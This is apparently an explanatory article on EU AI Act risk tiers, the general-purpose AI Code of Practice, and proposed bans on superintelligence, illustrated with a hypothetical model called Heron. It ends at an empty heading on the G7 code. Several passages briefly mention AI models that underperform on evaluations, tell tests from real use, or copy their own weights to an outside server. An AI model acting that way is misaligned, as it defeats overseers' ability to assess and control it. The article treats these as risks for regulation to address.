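# Risk-based AI regulation and prohibition: how the EU and the G7 respond to uncontrolled growth in AI capabilities

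## What is being compared: regulation by risk, licensing and prohibition

AI regulation is the set of laws and official codes that govern how companies develop, sell and use artificial intelligence (AI). Much of the debate now concerns general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which other companies can build into many products. Their abilities have grown fast, in ways their developers did not fully foresee. Governments can respond with a voluntary code, duties that increase with the risk, licences, a temporary pause or a permanent ban.

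The European Union (EU)'s AI Act of 2024, amended in 2026, imposes binding duties scaled to risk. The Group of Seven (G7), a club of large industrial democracies, has the Hiroshima code of 2023, a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. By early December 2026 neither had adopted a comprehensive prohibition, meaning a ban on all development of the most advanced AI. The AI Act does ban nine practices, listed on the European Commission's *AI Act* page, but it defines them by how AI is used, such as for social scoring or emotion recognition at work, and not by how capable the AI is.

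*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes wider bans proposed in US and UK bills against superintelligence, roughly AI that exceeds human abilities in most domains or could overpower human authorities. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 70 British lawmakers asked their prime minister to support the UK bill, and the government replied that a ban was not the right approach. US Senator Bernie Sanders plans to reintroduce his bill in 2027, according to *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a National Emergency* (Faisal, 2026).

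### The EU and the G7

The EU is a union of 27 states whose common institutions make binding law. The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in every member state without national parliaments having to pass their own versions. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supervises the companies that provide general-purpose models.

The G7, unlike the EU, cannot pass laws. Its members are the United States, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Italy. The French Foreign Ministry, in *France's action in the G7* (2025), describes a group with "no legal existence" and no permanent secretariat. Agreements its leaders reach on AI become law only if each government then legislates at home.

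One G7 member holds the presidency each year, hosts the summit, supplies the resources for the group's work and decides which outside countries to invite. The group's approach to AI seems to change with the presidency. Under Italy in 2024, the leaders adopted a mechanism to recognise companies that apply the Hiroshima code. Under Canada in 2025, their statement on AI dealt with helping businesses adopt it, especially small and medium-sized ones. Two summits are weak evidence of a pattern, but the G7 has no secretariat to keep its agenda steady. France has the presidency in 2026 and the United States takes over in 2027.

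The EU also takes part in the G7, represented by the presidents of the European Council and the European Commission. According to a Reuters report carried by Dunya News, it does not count as one of the seven members and never holds the presidency. France, Germany and Italy belong to both groups, so the AI Act is already law in three of the seven G7 countries. Their governments also support the voluntary code. The other four countries set their own domestic requirements.

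### Models, systems and providers

According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, developers create a model by passing very large amounts of text, images or other data through a network of simple connected units, a process called training. When the network makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, or "weights", to improve its performance. Developers don't write the resulting abilities by hand, so there is no specification that lists them.

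A system is the product people use, which combines a model with an interface, tools such as web access, and safeguards. The same model can be used in a chat assistant, a program that sorts job applications, and an agent, which is a system that acts with limited human oversight. A law can therefore set requirements for the model, the system or both. The provider is the company or person that develops a model or system and puts it on the market.

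Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It appeals to legislators because a company can estimate it before training begins, before there is a model to test. But it is an imperfect guide to a model's abilities. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from refinement after the initial training and from letting a model compute for longer while it works on an answer.

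### What "uncontrolled growth" means

The best-known measure of the pace comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. In a simple form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

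p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is exactly one half, and h is the model's "50% time horizon". It measures how hard a task the model can manage, and METR warns against reading it as the length of time an agent can work alone.

According to the figure Bengio and colleagues cite, the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In November METR's update for the last quarter, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported both fast progress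 and growing difficulty in measuring it.

Even where the time horizon is reliable, the same proportional increase can reflect different gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed horizons for 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans need. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were barely harder for AI. A jump from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. A government that extrapolates from the doubling time alone will misjudge how much ability each doubling adds.

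METR examined how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range of the estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and adds that METR attributes most of the acceleration, with some doubt, to AI doing research on AI. Outsiders cannot easily check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help rival developers move faster.

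The speed of AI development matters more because developers cannot always foresee its results. Bengio and colleagues note that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably and that tests before release do not reliably predict what a model will do in use. Some models can tell a test from real use, and in experiments some have underperformed when evaluated. In 2025 several developers could not rule out, after testing, that their new models would help a novice make a biological weapon, and released them with additional safeguards. The legal forms differ most on whether a model may be released when such a risk cannot be ruled out.

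The most serious worry is loss of control, when people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. This would require a system to have the necessary abilities, a tendency to act against human intentions, and an opening, such as permission to run code or access to cloud computers. Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the abilities, partly because agents failed at long tasks, but they worked from evidence published before December 2025. The time horizons of 2026 weaken that reason, but they do not settle the matter, because they do not measure what a system tends to do or what its owner permits.

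### Five legal forms

The main difference between types of AI law is whether a developer may proceed by default and who must prove what.

| Legal form | May a developer proceed by default? | Who must prove what? |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary code | Yes | Nobody has to prove anything in law; companies that join promise to test and report |
| Duties scaled to risk | Yes, if it carries out the duties for its risk tier | The provider shows that it did the required work; the authority shows grounds for restricting the model |
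| Licensing | No | The provider shows the authority that it meets the standard |
| Pause | No, until the stated conditions hold | Whoever wants to end the pause shows that the conditions hold |
| Prohibition | No | The authority shows that the model belongs to the banned class; proof of safety makes no difference |

A hypothetical company has just trained a model, Heron, with several times the compute of its last one. Tests show that Heron can find and exploit software weaknesses without help, but they don't settle whether it could guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. The company has added safeguards and wants to start selling access next month.

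Under a voluntary code, the company can start selling Heron whenever it likes. If it has joined the code, it has promised to look for such dangers and to publish something about them. A company that breaks this promise may lose customers or damage its reputation, but it does not break the law. Outsiders learn about the pathogen tests only if the company chooses to tell them.

When duties are scaled to risk, Heron can also go on sale without a permit, but its compute or abilities put it in a risk tier, a legal class with its own set of duties. The company might have to test for named dangers, reduce them, keep records and report accidents, and face fines if it does not. The open question about pathogens does not by itself keep Heron off the market, as long as the safeguards satisfy the rules. If the authority disagrees, it has to act, usually after Heron has reached its first users.

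Under licensing, the same doubt counts against the company. It cannot release Heron until an authority approves it, just as a new medicine cannot be sold until a regulator approves it. Bengio and colleagues point out that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours. A strict licensing test could therefore be impossible for any provider to pass, which would amount to a ban, while a lenient one could become a formality. If the company needs the licence before training, there are no test results for Heron yet, and the authority has to judge from the planned compute, the previous model and the company's precautions.

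Under a pause, Heron waits along with every other model above the line, however good its own test results, until the conditions for restarting are met. These might be a date, a scientific advance or an agreement between countries. If they are drafted so that nobody can tell whether they have been met, the pause has no end and becomes a prohibition in practice.

Under a prohibition, showing that Heron is safe would not help the company. The dispute would be over whether Heron meets the definition of a banned system, and the burden of proving that returns to the state. Heron is excellent at breaking into computers but may be mediocre at much else, so a ban on superintelligence could leave it lawful. Prohibition is the most severe of the five forms, but it may apply to the fewest models, and a government that relied on it alone could have no rule for Heron.

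That is one reason actual proposals mix the forms. The bill from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for violators, as Stan (2026) reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The AI Act mixes them too, prohibiting some practices and attaching duties to much of what it allows.

### Proportionality and precaution

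Two legal principles bear on the choice. Proportionality means that a measure should go no further than its aim requires, so that the burden fits the severity and likelihood of the harm. Precaution means that a government may act without full scientific proof where harm could be serious or irreversible. The EU's treaties apply proportionality to all EU action and precaution to environmental policy.

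They are easy to reconcile when the likelihood of harm is known, but nobody has a reliable estimate for loss of control. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may entrench ineffective or harmful rules, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to harm. Some delay is also unavoidable, because a major law usually takes years and the best systems improve from month to month.

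One of the two possible mistakes about Heron is easier to undo than the other. If an authority wrongly holds back a harmless model, people lose the use of it for a time, but the authority can reverse its decision. If a dangerous model is released, correction may come too late, especially if the provider has published the weights, which nobody can recall. This is a strong reason to put the burden of proof on the provider for the few most capable models, but a weak one for AI in general, most of which the European Commission considers to pose limited or no risk.

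## How the EU sorts AI by use, and what it bans

The AI Act sorts most AI by its "intended purpose", so the same model can be illegal in one product and almost free of duties in another. The Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as set out in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a marked-up copy of the current Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke).

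A company classifies its system by checking three articles in turn. If Article 5 lists the practice, the Act bans it. If the use is high-risk under Article 6, the company must meet many requirements before it can sell the system. Article 50 adds transparency duties for chatbots, image generators and a few other kinds of system, including those that are also high-risk. A company has almost no duties for a system outside all three articles.

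The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It also does not apply to research, testing or development before a product goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions.

### The banned practices

Eight of the nine bans took effect in February 2025. They cover:

- manipulating or deceiving people in ways likely to cause significant harm
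- exploiting people's age, disability or poverty in ways likely to cause significant harm
- social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated penalties
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from their profile or personality
- building facial recognition databases by indiscriminate scraping of images
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
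- inferring traits such as race, political opinions or sexual orientation from biometric data
- live biometric identification by police in public places, such as facial recognition

The ban on live identification by police has wide exceptions. A member state may allow it to find missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to locate suspects in listed serious crimes. The police need permission for each use from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start first and apply within 24 hours, but if the court or authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data.

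The ninth ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers AI that generates or alters realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their explicit consent, and AI that produces child sexual abuse material. The AI Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), added the ban when it amended the AI Act. It cites as a reason the widespread use of such systems, including "nudification" apps, since the Act was adopted.

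A provider breaks this ban if it intends the system to make such material. It also breaks the ban if the system's design, training or capabilities make such material a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not installed reasonable and adequate safeguards. Someone who uses a system breaks the ban only if they use it for the purpose of making the material.

The rule on foreseeable results is the closest Article 5 comes to banning a capability. But a provider can comply by adding safeguards, such as training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. The European Union also says in the preamble that the ban "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" involved. So an image model that could make these pictures stays legal if its provider reliably prevents it from making them. None of the nine bans would stop a company from training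 a more capable model.

### High-risk uses

An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to. This applies when the AI is a product covered by listed EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an independent assessment before sale. The European Commission gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example.

A stand-alone system is high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III of the Act. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the annex covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. Only certain uses within each area count, such as scoring exams, sorting CVs or deciding who gets a loan.

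A provider can judge for itself that a system with a listed use does not pose a significant risk, for example because the system only does a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. It must write down its reasons before sale, register the system in an EU database and show the reasons to any authority that asks. It cannot use this exception if the system profiles individuals, which means evaluating them by automated processing of their personal data. A system can still be high-risk even if a person approves each decision, according to Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines.

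Self-classification works only if companies understand which systems count as high-risk, and the official guidance was late. The Commission had to publish it by 2 February 2026 (datalawgy, 2026, *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*). The Commission was still collecting comments on a draft until 23 June.

The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks for as long as it is in use, control the quality of its training data, and test it before sale against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but the Act sets no numerical limit. The other main duties, according to the headings reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, cover technical documentation, automatic records, information for customers, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The provider must also complete a conformity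 assessment, which checks that the system meets the requirements, and monitor the system after sale. Organisations that use the system, called deployers, also have duties, and some must assess its effect on fundamental rights.

### Transparency duties, free uses and fines

Article 50 requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* quotes an exception for cases where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Providers must also put machine-readable marks on text, images, audio and video that their systems generate. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, some AI-generated text on matters of public interest, and the use of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation. These duties began on 2 August 2026, although systems already on the market had until 2 December to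 add the marks.

Most other uses are free of specific duties. Companies must still take measures to support AI literacy among their staff. The AI Omnibus weakened this duty, which previously required them to ensure, as far as they could, a "sufficient level" of AI literacy.

According to INNOQ's *Article 99*, an annotated copy of the penalty rules, the maximum fines are €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for a banned practice, €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities false information. Large companies face whichever figure is higher, so for a banned practice the 7% figure applies once turnover passes €500 million. Small and medium-sized companies face the lower figure, so one with a turnover of €10 million could pay at most €700,000 for a banned practice.

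### One model, four uses

Four companies build products on Heron, the hypothetical model that is good at hacking. One makes a spam filter, one a customer-service chatbot, and one a tool that ranks job applicants by their CVs. The fourth is a letting agency that scores prospective tenants on years of their social media posts and rejects those with low scores.

| Use of Heron | Legal position | Main duties | Rules apply from |
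|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Free of specific duties | Support staff's AI literacy | 2 February 2025 |
| Chatbot | Transparency duties | Tell people they are dealing with AI; mark generated output | 2 August 2026 |
| Hiring tool | High-risk | Risk management, data quality, testing, records, human oversight and assessment before sale | 2 December 2027 |
| Tenant scoring | Banned | Do not sell or use it | 2 February 2025 |

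The hiring tool clearly does not qualify for an exception. In its draft examples, the European Commission rules out any exception for a recruitment system whose recommendations affect which candidates employers see. Ranking applicants would also normally involve profiling, which is enough on its own to rule out the exception.

The letting agency breaks the law because it uses people's social behaviour against them in an unrelated part of their lives. If a bank used Heron to score borrowers on their repayment history, the data would relate to the decision, and the system would normally be legal but classed as high-risk.

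If a customer turns an ordinary chatbot into a hiring tool, the customer, rather than the chatbot's original provider, becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the duties that come with it. The original provider must then help with documents and technical access, unless it has clearly specified, for example in its terms, that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

### What the AI Omnibus postponed

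The requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus, which the EU published nine days before that date, postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the requirements for high-risk AI built into regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. It did not postpone the eight existing bans.

The European Union says it delayed the rules mainly because the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise them. Applying the rules anyway would have risked significantly higher costs. This argument is reasonable for companies that could not yet find out what the rules required. But the EU and its member states were responsible for much of the late preparation, and people rejected by hiring or credit software will wait longer for the Act's protections.

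Only eight of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of their single contact point for market surveillance by March 2026, although the deadline was 2 August 2025, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that cites a briefing from the European Parliament's think tank. This is an imperfect measure of readiness, since a country could have a working authority and be late with the paperwork, and more may have notified since March. Still, national delays matter more than delays in Brussels because national authorities will do much of the enforcement for high-risk systems.

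The main objection is that the delay rewards companies for selling early. HumanXAI (2026) reports critics' concern that a hiring tool released before December 2027 could stay outside the Act indefinitely unless its provider substantially alters it. The text of the AI Omnibus supports this concern. A provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, but those for private employers have no such deadline.

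The size of this gap depends on how often providers redesign their products, because a significant design change would end the exemption. AI companies update their systems frequently, so most hiring tools could come under the Act within a few years. But the rule could also discourage a provider from redesigning a tool that treats some applicants unfairly, because the improved version would lose the exemption and have to meet every requirement.

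### Why the tiers do not follow a model's abilities

If a provider replaced Heron with a successor that is far better at breaking into computers, the products built on it would probably stay in the same tiers, because they would still be used for the same things, such as filtering spam. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* has a checklist of six questions about matters such as the intended purpose, the type of product and the sensitive area, but none about how capable the underlying model is.

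A product that exposes more of the model's dangerous capabilities can even fall into a lower tier. The chatbot gives the public the most direct access to Heron, and a user might get it to help attack a computer network, yet Article 50 requires little more than disclosure. The hiring tool might show employers only a ranked list of names, but it is subject to the heaviest duties of the three legal products. Its provider must consider foreseeable misuse, but for a hiring tool that is more likely to mean unfair rejections than cyberattacks.

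A change after release does not necessarily lead to a new assessment either. For a high-risk system, a "substantial modification" is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A new hacking ability may do neither. If users discover an ability that Heron already had, the discovery does not count as a modification.

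The Commission can add high-risk uses to the list on its own authority, but only if they fall within the eight existing areas and are at least as risky as the uses already listed. It may consider how autonomously a system acts and how easily people can reverse the harm, so a system's abilities can count at this stage. Adding a ninth area or another ban would require new legislation. Nudification apps spread after the AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and the ban on them applied from December 2026. A delay of that length would be much more harmful for a model that could help someone make a pathogen.

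There is still a good case for sorting by use. A law based only on capability would miss a simple scoring program that can wrongly deny someone a job or a loan, and it would burden a spam filter just because it ran on a powerful model. Sorting by use works well for harms that come from a decision about a particular person, but poorly for dangers present in every product that uses a given model. For those, the EU relies on separate duties for the providers of general-purpose models.

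## What the EU requires of the most capable models

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it for the authorities and for companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce the large-scale harm their models could cause. An open-source licence can exempt a provider from some of the documentation duties, but not from the duties on systemic risk.

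These duties began on 2 August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### How a model comes to count as a systemic risk

A model can qualify through its capabilities or through a decision by the Commission. *Article 51*, as published by the European Commission, covers any model with "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. As the most advanced models improve, the capabilities needed to meet the definition rise, but the compute threshold changes only when the Commission amends it.

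Providers have to report their own models. The European Commission's *Article 52* gives them two weeks after a model meets the condition, or after they know it will. Providers usually know this before training starts, so the Commission could hear about Heron months before it goes on sale.

The duty to notify also covers a model that matches the best ones but was trained with less compute. The company has to decide for itself whether its model is that capable, and it has an obvious reason to decide that it isn't. It would be much harder for the company to dispute that a model had crossed the compute threshold.

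A provider can argue in its notification that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. For example, a company that used its compute inefficiently might show that its model is well behind the leaders. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the duties still apply while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end when the provider hears of the decision. If it rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold.

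The Commission can also designate a model without being notified, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The panel's alerts supplement the AI Office's own monitoring, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113*, a copy of part of the Act's preamble. The Commission uses the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include a model's capabilities, number of users and access to tools. A widely used model can therefore qualify even if it cost relatively little to train. The provider can request a reassessment after six months, but only if it has new reasons.

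A company that modifies someone else's model rarely takes on these duties. In the Commission's view, it becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Someone who downloaded an open version of Heron and removed its safeguards with a little extra training would be far below that threshold. The original provider therefore has to consider the risk that others will remove the safeguards before it publishes the weights.

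### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the Act sets four duties for a provider of a model with systemic risk:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and misuse

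*Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, as reproduced by Springlex, covers risks that may come from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of the model. It sets no limit on acceptable risk and does not require providers to get permission before releasing one.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with the Act, contains most of the detail. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the nine-month drafting of the safety chapter. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) sets out ten commitments for providers of models with systemic risk. It also states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

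### From identifying a risk to releasing the model

A company that signs the chapter first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which explains how it will manage the risks of all its models. The framework sets out risk tiers and the safeguards needed at each. The company must also estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier its existing models have reached. This gives the AI Office a forecast of capability growth from people who know what the company is building.

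The company then identifies the risks of the particular model. It must always consider four:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers
- loss of control

It must also look for other risks, such as those to critical infrastructure or democratic processes, and write scenarios for each risk it finds. For Heron, one scenario might be that a novice asks for help growing a pathogen, and another that Heron uses its hacking skills to copy its own weights to an outside server.

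The company then analyses the risks by testing the model and estimating the probability and severity of each harm. Testers need access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and they must be at least as skilled at drawing out the model's abilities as the people who might misuse it. They must also minimise the chance that the model deliberately underperforms. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 working days appropriate for most evaluations. The final estimate may be a number or a label such as "moderate".

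The company compares the results with the tiers it set in advance. For the four compulsory risks, tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. Heron's provider might set its first biological tier at helping trained scientists work faster, and its second at helping a novice complete steps they couldn't complete without the model. It might accept a model at the first tier if it has good safeguards, but reject one at the second whatever the safeguards.

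Heron's tests did not settle whether it could guide a novice. For such doubt, the Code requires a safety margin that allows for weak tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail. A cautious company would treat Heron as already in the second tier. But the Code does not set the size of the margin, so a less cautious company could decide that Heron is still safely below that tier.

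The safeguards must withstand attempts to get around them. They can include training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and limiting access to vetted users. The company must also protect the model's weights from theft by insiders, including the model itself, and by outside groups roughly equal to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. The Code covers foreign intelligence services, which could spend far more, only through a general reference to "other expected threat actors".

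A signatory may continue developing, selling or using the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take measures such as adding safeguards or holding back the release, and then repeat the assessment. It must explain its decision to the AI Office in a Model Report and describe the foreseeable conditions under which the explanation would stop being valid.

The company must update the report if further training, new tools or more computing time materially change what the model can do. It must normally also update the report every six months for its most capable models. Under the rules on high-risk uses, by contrast, a new ability might not lead to a new assessment.

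### Who signed, and what refusal costs

By August 2025 the Code's signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI already had their own safety frameworks, according to a comparison with the Code by the Future of Life Institute (2025). The Code therefore built on what leading companies were already doing, and a company could refuse to sign it and still have a safety policy.

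A company that refuses to sign the Code still has every duty in Article 55. It must show that it complies by "alternative adequate means", and the Commission assesses its arguments. It also missed a year of leniency, until August 2026, in which the AI Office treated signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment.

The Code is also becoming the standard for companies that did not sign it. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents general-purpose AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests show the Office expects providers to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". If he is right, a company that refuses to sign gains some freedom over its methods but has to design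 and defend them by itself.

### The company decides

The provider writes the criteria, applies them and decides whether to release the model. The AI Office receives documents during this process, but none of them needs its approval.

| Stage | What Heron's provider sends to the AI Office |
|---|---|
| Within two weeks of knowing that Heron will pass 10^25 FLOP | A notification that Heron meets the condition for systemic risk |
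| Within five working days of adopting its framework, which it must do at least two weeks before release | The full framework |
| By the day of release | The Model Report on Heron |
| After release | Updates to both documents and reports of serious incidents |

The AI Office may have had the company's general framework for months, but it might not see the assessment of Heron until the day Heron goes on sale. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 working days later. The interim report must justify the release but does not have to include the test results, so the public could be using Heron for three weeks before the AI Office sees the evidence that it is safe.

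The company must normally bring in independent evaluators, who have no veto. It chooses them itself, subject to rules on their expertise and independence. It can go ahead without them if it has searched and found nobody qualified, as long as it takes the extra uncertainty into account. It can also skip them if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model can be one released before July 2025, which nobody has had to assess under the Code, provided there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

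### Is it proportionate?

One argument for this arrangement is that the company knows how it trained the model and can test versions that nobody outside has seen. Another is that the science of evaluation changes quickly, so an official limit written into law in 2025 might already be obsolete. The amount of work required depends on the risk. Weaker models need less testing, small companies may give less detail, and the great majority of AI developers have none of these duties.

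Setting the criteria in advance also constrains providers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, acknowledges that providers choose their own level of acceptable risk, but argues that tiers fixed beforehand prevent them from adjusting that level to suit a release. For example, a company that has pledged in writing not to sell a model capable of guiding novices will find it awkward to sell one a month later.

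The Code still allows a company to revise its framework, however awkward that may be. The company must explain the change in a changelog and send the new version to the AI Office within five working days, but it does not have to wait for the office to agree. CSET's argument is therefore strongest where the AI Office reads the changelogs closely and a company fears the consequences of a poor explanation.

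The more basic objection is that companies set the limits on risks that mostly fall on other people. Two providers could get identical test results for models like Heron and follow their own frameworks, yet one could release its model and gain the customers while the other held back. The Code requires criteria to be "appropriate" and at least state of the art, which should rule out absurd ones, but it still leaves providers a wide range to choose from.

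Many experts supported stronger outside checks before the Code existed. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports a survey in which between 62% and 87% of experts, depending on the type of risk, agreed that independent audits before release would effectively reduce systemic risk. 98% thought such audits technically feasible. The survey measured opinion, not whether audits work, and an audit is not a licence. Still, the findings weaken the claim that outsiders could not carry out these checks.

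Proportionality is a good reason to require more work for more dangerous models, but not to let each company choose how much danger everyone else must accept. A shared upper limit for the four compulsory risks would restrict few providers, since most models would never come near it. It would be hard to define a limit that evaluators can measure, and for loss of control this may not yet be possible.

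### Models that stay inside the company

A model can be dangerous before it is released, because it could leak, escape its developers' control or help to build a more capable successor. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. The paper also cites a METR report from early 2026, which found that companies' internal models were on average about two months ahead of their public ones.

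How far the Act applies depends on where the company uses the model and whether it plans to sell it. If the provider plans to sell Heron in the EU, it already has some duties during development. It must notify the Commission, and if it has signed the Code, it must also run lighter tests at chosen points in training and stop if the risks become unacceptable. But Pistillo thinks it is unclear which activities before release the Act's exclusion for research and development covers. The AI Office also receives no Model Report during development, so it would find it hard to notice if a company skipped a test.

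It is less certain whether the duties apply if the company never sells Heron but lets its staff in the EU use it. The duties fall on providers that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, which would ordinarily mean offering it to someone else. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* reads the Act narrowly, as regulating only models placed on the EU market.

Pistillo sets out a way around this. The company would probably build Heron into an internal system, such as a coding agent with access to its servers. Making that system available to staff in the EU could amount to "putting into service", because the Act's definition includes supplying a system for the provider's own use in the Union. Under Recital 97, part of the Act's preamble, a provider that builds its own model into a system put into service should count as having placed the model on the market. Heron would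 then be subject to the duties in Article 55 even though nobody outside the company had used it.

The argument is plausible, but much of it depends on a recital, which can help a court interpret the law but cannot override its articles. Recital 97 also exempts purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that this exception does not cover models with systemic risk. Its more recent FAQ mentions only internal uses that are essential to a product or service or that affect people's rights. A model that writes the code for a company's next commercial model might well fit that description anyway.

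The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it will enforce the Act, but they do not bind providers. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

A company might also claim the Act's exception for AI that it develops and uses solely for scientific research. To work out what "scientific" means, Pistillo borrows from the EU's chemicals law, which separates small experiments under controlled conditions from research aimed at a product. On that basis, the exception would cover a small model that researchers deliberately train to deceive so that they can study deception, but not a model that makes the company's training runs more efficient. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, as Pistillo accepts, because some pure science is done on a very large scale and basic research can later become part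 of a product.

The widest gap concerns models that never enter the EU. Suppose the company keeps Heron in California and only its American staff use it. The Act covers AI systems outside the EU when people in the EU use their output, so sending research results to colleagues in Dublin might bring the internal system within its scope. But that rule refers to systems, and the systemic-risk duties apply to models. If nobody in the EU uses Heron or its output, none of Pistillo's arguments applies.

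The AI Office might still learn that Heron exists. If the company has signed the Code and sells another model in the EU, its report on that model must describe how the company plans to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. That would reveal something about Heron's work, but EU law would not require the company to assess Heron's risks. California's SB 53 does expressly require large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

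## The G7's voluntary code and its reporting system

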